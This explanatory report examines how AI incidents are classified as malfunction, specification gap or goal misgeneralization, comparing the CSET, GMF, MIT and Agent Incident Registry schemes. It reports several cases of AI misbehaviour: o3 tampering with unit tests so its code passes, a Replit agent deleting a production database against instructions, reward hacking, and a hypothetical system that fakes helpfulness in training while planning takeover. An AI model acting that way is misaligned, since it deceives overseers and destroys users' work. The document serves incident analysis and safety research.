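# Classifying AI incidents as malfunction, specification gap or goal misgeneralization

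## AI incidents and three kinds of cause

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused or nearly caused harm. For example, a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or a law firm files a motion citing court decisions that a language model made up. Regulators, companies and researchers collect such cases to prevent similar ones, so they need to know why the system behaved as it did.

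An AI incident can be a malfunction, in which part of the system broke. It can also come from a specification gap, in which the system worked as built and did what its instructions or training reward specified, but they specified the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, the people who trained the system specified the right thing, but it learned a different goal that produced the same behavior until conditions changed. The three can look identical from the outside, and each calls for a different fix. Classifying an incident therefore requires evidence that distinguishes them, which may not always exist.

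### What counts as an incident

In an invented case, a delivery robot carrying groceries along the pavement rolls off the kerb into a cycle lane. A cyclist swerves, falls and breaks a wrist. The robot touches nobody and completes its delivery.

This case would qualify for the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The test for implication is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Here it would not have. Under the guide, an implicated system need not have a proven technical defect. If the cyclist had wobbled and stayed upright, the event would still qualify as a near harm, because something outside the system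 prevented the injury. It usually would not qualify if the robot's own safety sensor had stopped it at the kerb.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, defines AI incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The case in which the cyclist stays upright is instead classed as an "AI hazard".

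The European Union's AI Act is narrower still. *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of a short list of grave outcomes, such as death, serious harm to health or serious damage to property. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording. The Act does not define "incident" on its own. A wobble would not be grave enough to count as a serious incident, but a broken wrist probably would, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts temporary impairment of a bodily function as serious harm.

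*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the field still divided over whether to count events that could have caused harm but did not. This matters for studying causes because a near miss and an accident can have the same cause. If a robot cuts off a hundred cyclists without harm and then makes another fall, all 101 events are evidence about the cause, but a collection limited to realised harm would include only the last.

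The term "malfunction" is less clear, because the OECD definition lists it beside "development" and "use" without distinguishing the three. A robot with a badly chosen reward could fall under development, because somebody chose the reward, or under malfunction, because the robot did not do what its owners hoped. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets a malfunction as any function "not performing as intended", or a failure to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. Its examples range from temporary downtime to "unexpected system behaviour", and it advises against treating incident and malfunction as strictly distinct.

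That reading covers all three causes. A robot with a flawed reward may match its documentation fully and still not perform "as intended", if it was meant to avoid knocking cyclists off their bicycles. The EU wording is there to trigger a report, and the OECD wording is there to let countries count the same events. A broad definition is sensible for both purposes, but it means that a reader who finds "malfunction" on a form cannot infer that anything broke.

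### One accident, three causes

In the narrower engineering sense, a malfunction is a component fault, meaning that some part of the system departed from its own design. Suppose the robot's design calls for a fresh camera image ten times a second. A bug in a software update makes the images queue up, so the planning software sees the cycle lane as it was two seconds ago. The lane was empty then, so the robot rolls out. A design document specifies how quickly images should arrive, and there may be a log showing that they arrived late.

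Now suppose that every part works. The company trained the robot by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. The reward gave points for prompt delivery and deducted many for touching a person, but nobody thought about cyclists who have to swerve. Pulling out in front of a bicycle saves several seconds and loses no points as long as the cyclist gets out of the way, so training favoured it. This is a specification gap, in which the system does what its instructions, reward or requirements specify, but these do not capture what its makers wanted.

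When a system scores well on a flawed objective without doing what its designers wanted, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking if the objective is a training reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as very common across many types of AI system. Language models are also susceptible, because human feedback can reward an answer for looking correct when the task remains undone (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Specification gaps can also occur in systems that don't learn. If the robot followed a hand-written rulebook with no entry for cycle lanes, it would still go off the same kerb.

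For the last version, suppose the company got the reward right, penalising the robot whenever anyone, including a cyclist, has to brake or swerve. But training took place in a town where pedestrians wait for the lane to clear before they step out. There, "cross when the lane is clear" and "cross when the people beside you cross" produce nearly the same behaviour and reward, and the robot happened to learn to follow people. The company then launches the robot in a city where pedestrians dart through gaps in the bicycle traffic. The robot follows them out, but moves more slowly than they do. Its cameras detect the cyclist, and it would have waited if it had nobody to follow.

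This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a real experiment similar to the invented robot example. During training, an agent in a simulated 3D world was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. An expert bot in the same world knew the order, and the agent learned to copy its path. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed. It steered skilfully around obstacles while collecting repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards.

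When Shah and colleagues say a system has a "goal", they mean that it behaves as though it were optimising for that goal, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. They are not claiming that the system has an inner life. Their formal definition adds a condition about what the system is still able to do, which matters when investigators test for it.

A flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the standard example of a goal going wrong under a perfect reward, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to head for the end of the level instead. The paper adds that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and then also see it generalise badly.

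### What depends on the label

If the images arrived late, the company should repair the software and check that they now arrive on time. The reward and the training can stay as they are.

If the reward ignored swerving cyclists, there is nothing to repair, but somebody has to decide what the robot should do around bicycles, write that into the requirements or the reward, and retrain it. When a system's work is hard to judge, giving it the right feedback in training is itself a research problem. Shah and colleagues (2025) use the term "amplified oversight" for a family of methods in which AI systems help a human judge notice flaws the judge would otherwise miss.

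If the robot learned to follow pedestrians, better feedback would help little, because the feedback was already correct. The robot needs training in places where following people and checking the lane lead to different results. This is an example of "robust training", the 2025 paper's term for widening the range of situations a system encounters during training.

A small experiment from the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues illustrates the last remedy. In a simple grid world, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps. Monsters are almost always present during those steps, so these agents learned to prioritise shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and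 then kept prioritising shields over apples, although the shields were now useless. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had also experienced the grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The reward was the same for all the agents, and only the length of their training episodes differed. This is an easy case because the researchers knew which situation was missing from training, whereas after a real accident, most of the effort goes into finding it.

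A company that mislabels an incident will apply the wrong fix. Suppose a robot's reward ignores cyclists, but the engineers blame the camera and replace it. The new camera passes every test, as the old one would have, and the robot still pulls out in front of bicycles.

A subtler mistake is to treat a wrongly learned goal as a flaw in the reward. Suppose the robot follows pedestrians and a cyclist gets hurt. The company concludes that the penalty was too small, doubles it, and retrains the robot in the same town. The training score is *D* − *λS*, where *D* is the points for deliveries, *S* is the number of times someone has to brake or swerve, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. People in the training town hardly ever have to brake or swerve, whether the robot checks the lane or follows pedestrians, so *S* is close to zero in both cases. Both kinds of robot also earn about the same *D*, so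 no value of *λ* will favour one over the other.

The reverse error is just as easy to make. If the reward contains no penalty for making cyclists swerve, training in ten more cities won't teach the robot to stop cutting in front of them. If the cause is a queue of stale images, retraining the model in a simulator where images arrive promptly won't help, because the queue will still delay images on the street.

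These errors are hard to catch because accidents of this kind are rare. A few months without an accident will follow almost any intervention, even a useless one, and the people who chose it will reasonably think they were right. A hasty fix can also destroy evidence. Reinstalling the old software, for example, erases the queue of late images. EU law partly addresses this risk. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

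### Incidents that belong to none of the three

Many incidents have some other cause, and forcing them into these three classes would make the classes less useful. Misuse is the clearest example. When a fraudster clones a voice to talk a victim out of their savings, the cloning tool works as designed and the harmful goal is the fraudster's. Atherton and McGregor list misuse separately from failure. They also separate security incidents, such as an attacker manipulating a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. Calling all of these specification gaps because somebody should have required the system to refuse would make that class too broad to separate from the others. One can imagine a requirement that would have prevented the harm in almost any incident.

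Capability failure is harder to distinguish because nobody outside the system intended any harm. The system could not do the task in the conditions it met. In heavy snow, the robot's vision model may be unable to make out a cyclist even though the camera works, the reward is sound and the robot is not following anyone, so a wrong goal is not needed to explain the failure. The sphere-visiting agent showed both kinds of failure. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, whereas behind the misleading bot it moved competently towards the wrong spheres. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also distinguishes a system that performs poorly in general once conditions shift from one that still efficiently pursues a wrong objective. The remedy for the robot's failure in snow is a better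 vision model, or a rule that keeps it indoors when it snows.

Other harms come from missing information or from the way several actors interact. In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They also set aside "structural" harms, in which many people, organisations or systems interact and changing any one of them would not have prevented the outcome.

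Several of these explanations can fit a single event. A newspaper report of a court filing with made-up citations, for example, would read the same whichever explanation was true. The AI Incident Database uses such citations to illustrate "failure", a category that covers anything harmful a system does contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations. The tool's search component may have crashed and the language model invented citations in place of the missing results, which would be a malfunction. Human raters may have rewarded drafts that looked well sourced, which would be a specification gap. The tool may have trained only on questions that had a real precedent and learned to supply a citation whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or it may have been unable to tell a real case from a plausible one.

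## What existing classification schemes record about causes

If an investigator finds out why the tool invented those citations, other people can use the answer only if there is a standard way to record it. Several groups have published taxonomies, or sets of labels, for AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues divide them into taxonomies of harm, which describe what an incident did to people, and taxonomies of cause. The AI Incident Database hosts both kinds, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

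The delivery robot examples are a simple test for each taxonomy. A taxonomy should give different labels to the robot whose camera images arrived late (a malfunction), the robot whose reward did not account for swerving cyclists (a specification gap) and the robot that learned to follow pedestrians (goal misgeneralization). Ideally, it would also have a separate label for the robot that cannot make out a cyclist in snow (a capability failure).

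### The first CSET taxonomy

The oldest taxonomy in the database comes closest. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, devised it, and McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, announced it on the database's blog. One of its fields, "causative factors within AI system", has three options, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defines as follows:

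- **Specification:** the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc".
- **Robustness:** "features or changes in its environment", or in what it took as input, led the system to operate unsafely.
- **Assurance:** the system "could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation".

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their labels. The annotators chose specification for 45 incidents, robustness for 35 and assurance for 16, and marked 22 as unclear. That makes 118 labels on about 100 incidents, so some incidents have more than one.

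The robot whose reward ignored cyclists clearly belongs under specification, but so does the robot that follows pedestrians. The definition compares behaviour with what the designers intended, and they intended the robot to check the lane. It does not distinguish between a bad reward and a good reward from which the robot learned something else. Even the robot with late images did not behave as its designers intended, so specification, read literally, covers nearly every accident. The annotators must have read it more narrowly, since they used it for fewer than half of their cases, but those 45 incidents are not necessarily all specification gaps in the sense used here.

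Robustness is nearly as broad. The pedestrian follower went wrong after a move to a new city, and a new city and snow both count as changes in the environment. Selecting the incidents that carry both labels would not isolate goal misgeneralization. It would include the pedestrian follower, but also a robot that has a badly chosen reward and happens to see poorly in snow, because a pair of labels does not show whether the two problems were related.

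There is no separate option for a broken part. An annotator might put the late images under robustness, because the planning software received bad inputs, or under assurance, if an operator tried to stop the robot and couldn't. A later reader couldn't tell from either label that the fault was a queue of stale images.

The same taxonomy has a field for "probable level of intent". The annotators marked 72 incidents as accidents, meaning that the harm arose from the system acting in an unexpected way. They marked four as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear. This field does not distinguish between the versions of the robot, because all of them surprised the company and so count as accidents.

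CSET's second taxonomy concentrates on harm. Its main purposes were to identify tangible and intangible harm, to separate harm events from near misses, and to reduce variation between annotators, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* plot variables such as the sector, the system's autonomy and whether the incident happened during a test, but none of them plots a cause.

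### Goals, Methods, and Failures

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) was a direct attempt to classify the causes of AI incidents from public reports. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes its three linked lists of labels. The first covers what the system was for, such as face recognition. The second covers how its makers built it, for example with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The third covers technical causes of failure, such as "concept drift", in which the patterns a model learned stop holding as the world changes.

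News reports usually make the system's purpose clear and say little about its workings, so the annotator moves from the one to the other in six steps:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal.
2. Look up earlier incidents in the database with the same goal, and note the methods those systems used.
3. Gather what specialists know about systems of this kind.
4. Infer the likely methods.
5. Search the database again, this time for incidents that share those methods.
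6. Infer the likely causes of failure from the reports, the labels on the earlier incidents and the specialist knowledge.

Each label comes with the passage from the report that supports it, a comment explaining the choice, and a confidence level. "Known" means that the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means that it probably does. This improves on the CSET field, which has no option between a plain label and "unclear", because later readers can discard or check the "potential" labels.

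The method has a weakness in its use of earlier incidents. An annotator who sees several past translation failures labeled "limited training data" has a reason to suspect the same cause in the next one. But those labels are evidence about translation systems in general, and the annotator would have the same evidence if this particular system had simply crashed. If the earlier labels were also guesses, the annotator can mistake repeated guesses for a pattern.

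Pittaras and McGregor reported a pilot in which PhD-level researchers and engineers annotated 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The annotators assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes to each incident, and marked 51% of all labels "potential" rather than "known". The "potential" share was probably higher for causes alone, because goals made up about a sixth of the labels and were, according to the paper, nearly always known. If every goal label was "known", about 61% of the labels for methods and causes combined were "potential".

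The average is nearly four causes per incident partly because the list counts different kinds of things as causes. In one of the paper's examples, a system has "distributional bias", a skew in what it learned from its data, and its makers cannot diagnose or fix the bias because of "lack of transparency" in the model. The bias produces the bad output, and the lack of transparency explains why the bias persists. Both may be worth recording, but only the bias is an alternative to a malfunction or a flawed reward as an explanation of what the system did.

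The AI Incident Database's *GMF* now lists "generalization failure" as a known technical failure in 68 incidents, more than any other, and as a potential one in 24 more. Despite the similar name, the term is broader than goal misgeneralization. In ordinary machine-learning usage, it covers any case in which a model does worse on new data than on its training data. The robot in snow is an example, and arguably so is the robot that follows pedestrians. Counting all 68 incidents as wrongly learned goals would therefore include an unknown number of systems that were just bad at the task.

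GMF has an advantage over a fixed list because annotators can create new tags as they need them. They could add separate tags for a component fault, a flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal. They would still need evidence to choose between these tags, and the pilot suggests that public reports often don't contain it.

GMF labels also cover only part of the database. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 labeled incidents in 2024, when the database held more than 750. By March 2026 it held 1,366, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Some unlabeled incidents are outside GMF's scope, because the taxonomy covers technical failures and the database also includes cases such as political deepfakes, where the technology works and the harm comes from its use.

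### Incident 72: "good morning"

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their method with incident 72 in the database. In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted on Facebook a photograph of himself in front of a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. According to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* (2017), Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police received several complaints and arrested him, reportedly before any Arabic-speaking officer had seen the post. They released him a few hours later.

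One news report in the database blamed a "software malfunction". The GMF annotators began with the goal, translation, and retrieved two similar incidents, rather than copying the reporter's word and filing the case as a malfunction. In one incident, Google Translate had paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a Chinese app had translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

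The annotators chose "neural network" and "distributional learning" as the methods, based on a report that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation. Distributional learning means learning what words mean from the words that appear around them. For the causes, the annotators had another report that translation software often mistranslates Arabic, which has many dialects. They also drew on specialist knowledge that translation models do badly on languages and dialects with little training text. They settled on two causes, distributional bias and limited training data.

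The annotators' reading is better supported than the reporter's. Quartz also found that Google Translate got the same phrase wrong, rendering it as "become them". When two companies' systems both mistranslate a phrase, the phrase is probably hard to translate, and a bug at one company is a less likely explanation. A bug is still possible, because Google's mistake was different and Facebook had finished switching to neural translation only that August. Someone at Facebook could have checked by rerunning the caption through the same model and looking at the logs. The annotators couldn't do this, and the evidence for their two labels is mostly about Arabic translation in general.

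The labels also do not correspond neatly to the three causes. Too little training data for a dialect points to a capability failure. There was arguably a specification gap as well, because Facebook showed translations automatically, and if nobody required the system to withhold doubtful ones, it worked as specified. There is little sign of goal misgeneralization, because nothing in the reports suggests that the system was competently pursuing some other goal. GMF has no label for the decision to arrest a man based on a machine translation, because it records only technical causes.

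### The MIT taxonomies

The most widely applied labels come from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks compiled by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It has a causal taxonomy and a "domain" taxonomy, which sorts risks by type. Language models assign the labels and can cover far more incidents than CSET or GMF annotators could.

The MIT causal taxonomy records which entity caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and when in the system's life it arose. The AI Incident Database has MIT classifications for 988 incidents.

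| Question | Most common answer | Next | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment: 958 | Pre-deployment: 22 | 8 |

On the larger set of incidents that MIT now tracks, about half count as intentional and 2% as pre-deployment, according to MIT's *Incident Overview*.

These answers are useful for removing misuse from a collection. A researcher studying system failures can set aside a voice-cloning fraud, for example, because it is human and intentional. But the answers do not separate the three causes. Every version of the delivery robot hurt someone unintentionally and after deployment. Under Entity, either answer is defensible for both the flawed reward and the wrongly learned goal. The definition assigns harm to humans if it comes from human actions such as choosing poor training data.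 Choosing a bad reward is a similar mistake, and somebody also chose the training town. But the definition assigns harm from an AI system's own decisions to the AI, and the robot itself decided to pull out in front of the bicycle.

The domain taxonomy mainly classifies harms, but two subdomains of its last domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", bear on causes. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Its definition lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralization together as ways this behaviour can arise. Subdomain 7.3 covers lack of capability or robustness, where a system fails to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions.

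This is the only one of the database's taxonomies with separate categories for misaligned goals and lack of ability. It puts both the robot that cuts in for the reward and the robot that follows pedestrians under 7.1, and the robot in snow under 7.3. The robot whose images arrive two seconds late would presumably also go under 7.3, since the delay makes it unreliable. The taxonomy therefore does not separate the two kinds of wrong goal from each other, or a broken part from an inadequate one.

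Of the 261 incidents in the last domain, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, leaving eight across the other four subdomains. Therefore, at most eight of the 988 incidents (under 1%) have the label for misaligned goals.

The figure of under 1% may understate how many incidents wrong goals cause. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), one reason is that the language model has to choose a single category, and most of the alternatives describe a harm. A made-up court citation may go under "false or misleading information", and a biased hiring tool under "unfair discrimination", whatever caused them. The update suggests scoring how relevant every category is to an incident, which would ease this problem.

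News reports also seldom contain enough information to show that a system had a wrong goal. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched public sources for AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own, describes the same difficulty. If a coding agent deletes files without being asked, it may have been pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The paper calls the boundary "inherently blurred", and its classifier was instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That rule is reasonable for a study that wants to avoid false alarms, but it means doubtful cases tend to be classified as incapability. The paper predicts that incapability will become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve.

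MIT's *Incident Timeline* shows that the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share of intentional incidents rose every year and incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images increased dramatically. A surge of fraud and deepfakes would shrink the share of every kind of system failure, even if the number of failures stayed the same or grew, so the decline does not mean that wrong goals have replaced lack of capability or robustness as a cause. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), an earlier analysis of 499 incidents involving generative AI, likewise found that most arose from how people used the systems.

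### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection devoted to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. It catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must include a source and a verbatim quotation that supports it, and information the source doesn't give is marked as unknown.

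The registry assigns every record one of four "causal roles". In 380 records the agent acted, in 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on the system's output, and in two researchers only elicited a response. The roles record who did what, but not why. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which even the role was debatable.

A separate field records how each event came to light. The most relevant option is "safety failure", for events in which no adversary supplied a trigger. Of these 92 events, 87 involved actual harm. The field is useful for filtering out attacks, which leaves the events that a malfunction, a specification gap or goal misgeneralization might explain. However, the taxonomy has no field for distinguishing among these three causes.

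In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to make changes. The registry codes the agent as "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without separate approval but was working on a task that a user had given it. This code describes how much freedom the agent had. It would be the same whether a software fault had dropped the instructions from the agent's input, training had rewarded finishing tasks regardless of such instructions, the agent had learned a goal that overrode them, or it had been unable to keep track of them.

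Kumar and colleagues also map their records to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. "Rogue Agents" covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their intended function or authorised scope, including agents that an attacker operates. "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" covers an agent's unsafe use of a tool it is permitted to use. Both labels depend on how an agent's actions relate to its function or permissions, so a bug or a wrongly learned goal could lead to either one. Of the 487 records, 36 fall outside the OWASP list, mostly because they concern perception or planning failures in non-generative systems. The delivery robot would probably be among them.

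The registry's focus on attackers and permissions suits its purpose of helping people test the security of agents. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and they consider this conflict of interest relevant to how they collected and coded the records. Adding a field for causes might not help much, because the sources for 390 of the records did not show how any safeguards had performed, and a flaw in a training reward is usually harder for an outsider to discover.

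### Schemes from outside the databases

Investigators with access to internal records can use finer categories. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) classifies 150 incidents from systems with several interacting AI components, and includes only incidents with a documented root-cause analysis. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects' public post-mortems and issue trackers, and 53 were anonymised reports from companies. The paper identifies 23 types of failure and groups them by the boundary between components where the failure began. This grouping suits the late images well, since they went wrong between the camera and the planning software. It suits a wrongly learned goal less well, because the goal sits inside a single trained model.

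*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes three groups of factors: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent can use, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. According to the paper, a reward function spans these groups, because it is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. A specification gap in the reward could therefore appear under two headings.

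Official report forms leave more to the person who fills them in. The European Commission template that Sidhu and colleagues describe includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause for a final report. On the OECD's proposed form, the reporter states whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The form has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and space to describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. A company could report any of the three causes on either form, but a regulator could count them only by reading the answers and classifying them again.

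The closest scheme to a three-way division comes from writing about catastrophic risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "malfunction" for all failures that could lead to loss of control, then divides them into misalignment and "pure malfunction". It lists goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization among the hypotheses about how misalignment arises. Pure malfunction includes reliability problems as well as component faults. The playbook's example is strange prompts that made early GPT models respond erratically, which could happen without any code or hardware breaking.

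*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that investigators should trace an observed failure to "specification, learning, execution, or their interaction" before blaming the objective. In this scheme, the delivery robot's flawed reward belongs under specification, its habit of following pedestrians under learning, and the late images under execution. "Learning" is broader than goal misgeneralization because it also covers systems that learn nothing useful, and "execution" would probably include the robot in snow. The paper analyses possible catastrophes and does not provide a procedure for labelling incidents.

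### The schemes compared

The table shows where each scheme would put the three causes.

| Scheme | Malfunction | Specification gap | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CSET taxonomy | No option of its own | "Specification" | Also "specification", possibly with "robustness" |
| GMF | Annotators can add a tag | Annotators can add a tag | Annotators can add a tag; "generalization failure" is too broad |
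| MIT causal taxonomy | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Probably 7.3, with capability failure | 7.1, if it leads to reward hacking | 7.1 |
| Agent Incident Registry | "Safety failure" | "Safety failure" | "Safety failure" |
| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | "Pure malfunction", with reliability problems | A possible source of misalignment | A possible source of misalignment |
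| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | "Execution" | "Specification" | "Learning", with other failures to learn |

None of the incident taxonomies in the table offers malfunction, specification gap and goal misgeneralization as three separate options. The best way to record them would be to add three tags to GMF, which already lets classifiers mark a label as uncertain and attach the evidence for it. The definitions would need to be stricter than CSET's to give a flawed reward and a wrongly learned goal different labels.

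## Deciding what the system was supposed to do

Classifying an incident as a malfunction, a specification gap or goal misgeneralization requires a standard to compare the system with, which may be a part's design, the designers' wishes or the training reward. People who choose different standards can label the same accident differently, even if they have a complete record of it.

Even the classification of the late camera images depends on what the design required. The robot's design called for a fresh image ten times a second, so a queue that delivers two-second-old images is a malfunction. If the engineers had written only "ten images a second", the queue would satisfy the design because it still delivers images at that rate. The delay would then be a specification gap, since nobody specified how old an image could be.

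### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of specification, which this report calls objectives. Their example is a robot that carries a mug. The ideal objective is what the designers want, which is for the mug to arrive within a certain time without the robot breaking anything. The design objective is what they build into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed objective is what the robot's behaviour actually serves in use.

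If the harm comes from a difference between the ideal and design objectives, the cause is a specification gap. If the robot's behaviour departs from the design objective, the robot may have learned the wrong goal, but a slipping gripper or poor vision would produce the same mismatch. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding specification gaps than for telling the other causes apart.

Classifying an incident also requires knowing what the design objective was, and there is often more than one possibility. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. The model learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner treat this as misspecification, because the tool's proxy goal was to favour people who resembled past hires. But if a project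 brief had asked for strong candidates, and the person classifying the incident took the design objective from that brief, the design objective would match the ideal one. The same tool would then appear to have learned the wrong goal from its data.

The ideal objective can be uncertain too. Rudner and Toner write that the ideal for social media recommendations would "presumably" be to keep users engaged without radicalising some of them. They had to infer this, as outsiders usually do. After an accident, it is easy to assume that the designers wanted to avoid the harm that occurred, and this makes almost any incident look like a specification gap.

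A comment under DeepMind's post on specification gaming adds a fourth level, the "implementation specification", because even a reward that perfectly captures the task has to be implemented correctly. Suppose the delivery company's requirements told engineers to penalise any swerve, but the programmer who wrote the reward code forgot cyclists. The cause is a specification gap if the reward code is the standard, because the robot did what the code rewarded. It becomes a malfunction if the standard is the requirements, since the reward code is then a part of the system that departed from its design.

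### A coding model that deletes tests

People were using "reward hacking" to describe the habit of cheating on tasks shown by o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. For example, it tampered with the unit tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to this use of the term on *steve2152's Shortform*, his page of short posts. Reward hacking requires a training reward, and a customer's session normally has none, so Byrnes thought it was wrong for a customer to say that o3 had hacked one.

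Byrnes saw two possible explanations for o3's cheating. The training process may have rewarded some answers that o3 reached by cheating, which would be a specification gap. Or OpenAI may have made its training cheat-proof, but the model learned a ruthless focus on results that led it to cheat after release, which would be goal misgeneralization. Another participant quoted Anthropic's statement that similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from reward hacking during training. Byrnes then became more sympathetic to the first explanation for o3, but he still rejected the customer's use of the term.

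In reply, Rauno Arike proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for any objective, including one a user types into a prompt. Under this proposal, the user's words can also be a standard for what the system was supposed to do. The table applies the terms used here to the cases they discussed.

| Standard | Label if the model deletes the tests |
|---|---|
| A prompt to rewrite the code and get all tests to pass | Specification gap in the prompt |
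| A prompt to debug the code and not cheat | No gap in the prompt; the model disobeyed it for some other reason |
| A training reward that sometimes paid for cheating | Specification gap in the reward |
| A training reward that never paid for cheating | Goal misgeneralization, if the model was competently pursuing another goal |

Byrnes thought the second prompt plainly ruled out specification gaming, and Arike agreed. Arike considered a prompt that combines the two, asking the model to get all tests to pass and not cheat, a corner case because the label would then depend on what "don't cheat" implies. The first and last rows can also describe the same event, because someone can give a careless prompt to a model whose training reward was sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes both kinds of gap by defining goal misspecification to cover an imperfect goal from "a developer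 or user". A record labelled only "specification gap" therefore does not show whether OpenAI or its customer should change something.

### Shah's quiz

Knowing exactly what happened does not always help either. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their designers want. They often divide failures into outer misalignment, where the training signal does not capture what the designers want, and inner misalignment, where the trained system does not pursue what the signal rewards. For trained systems, these correspond roughly to specification gaps and goal misgeneralization.

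In 2022 Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, informally quizzed more than ten people who worked full-time on alignment. In the first scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the pull requests they judge useful, and the system receives a reward for each merge. The programmers judge correctly every time during training. After release, the system builds "human farms", where captive people spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

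The second scenario has the same training, correct judgements and farms, but the system had noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, and was already planning to take over the world.

A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent because the second scenario is the first with more information. If the extra detail makes the case clearly inner, someone who hasn't heard it should answer "inner" or "can't tell". Answering "outer" would make sense for someone who thought the hidden plan very unlikely, but Shah expected most people to find it reasonably likely. One researcher later defended the "outer" answer on roughly these grounds, calling the first scenario ambiguous but much more likely to be outer.

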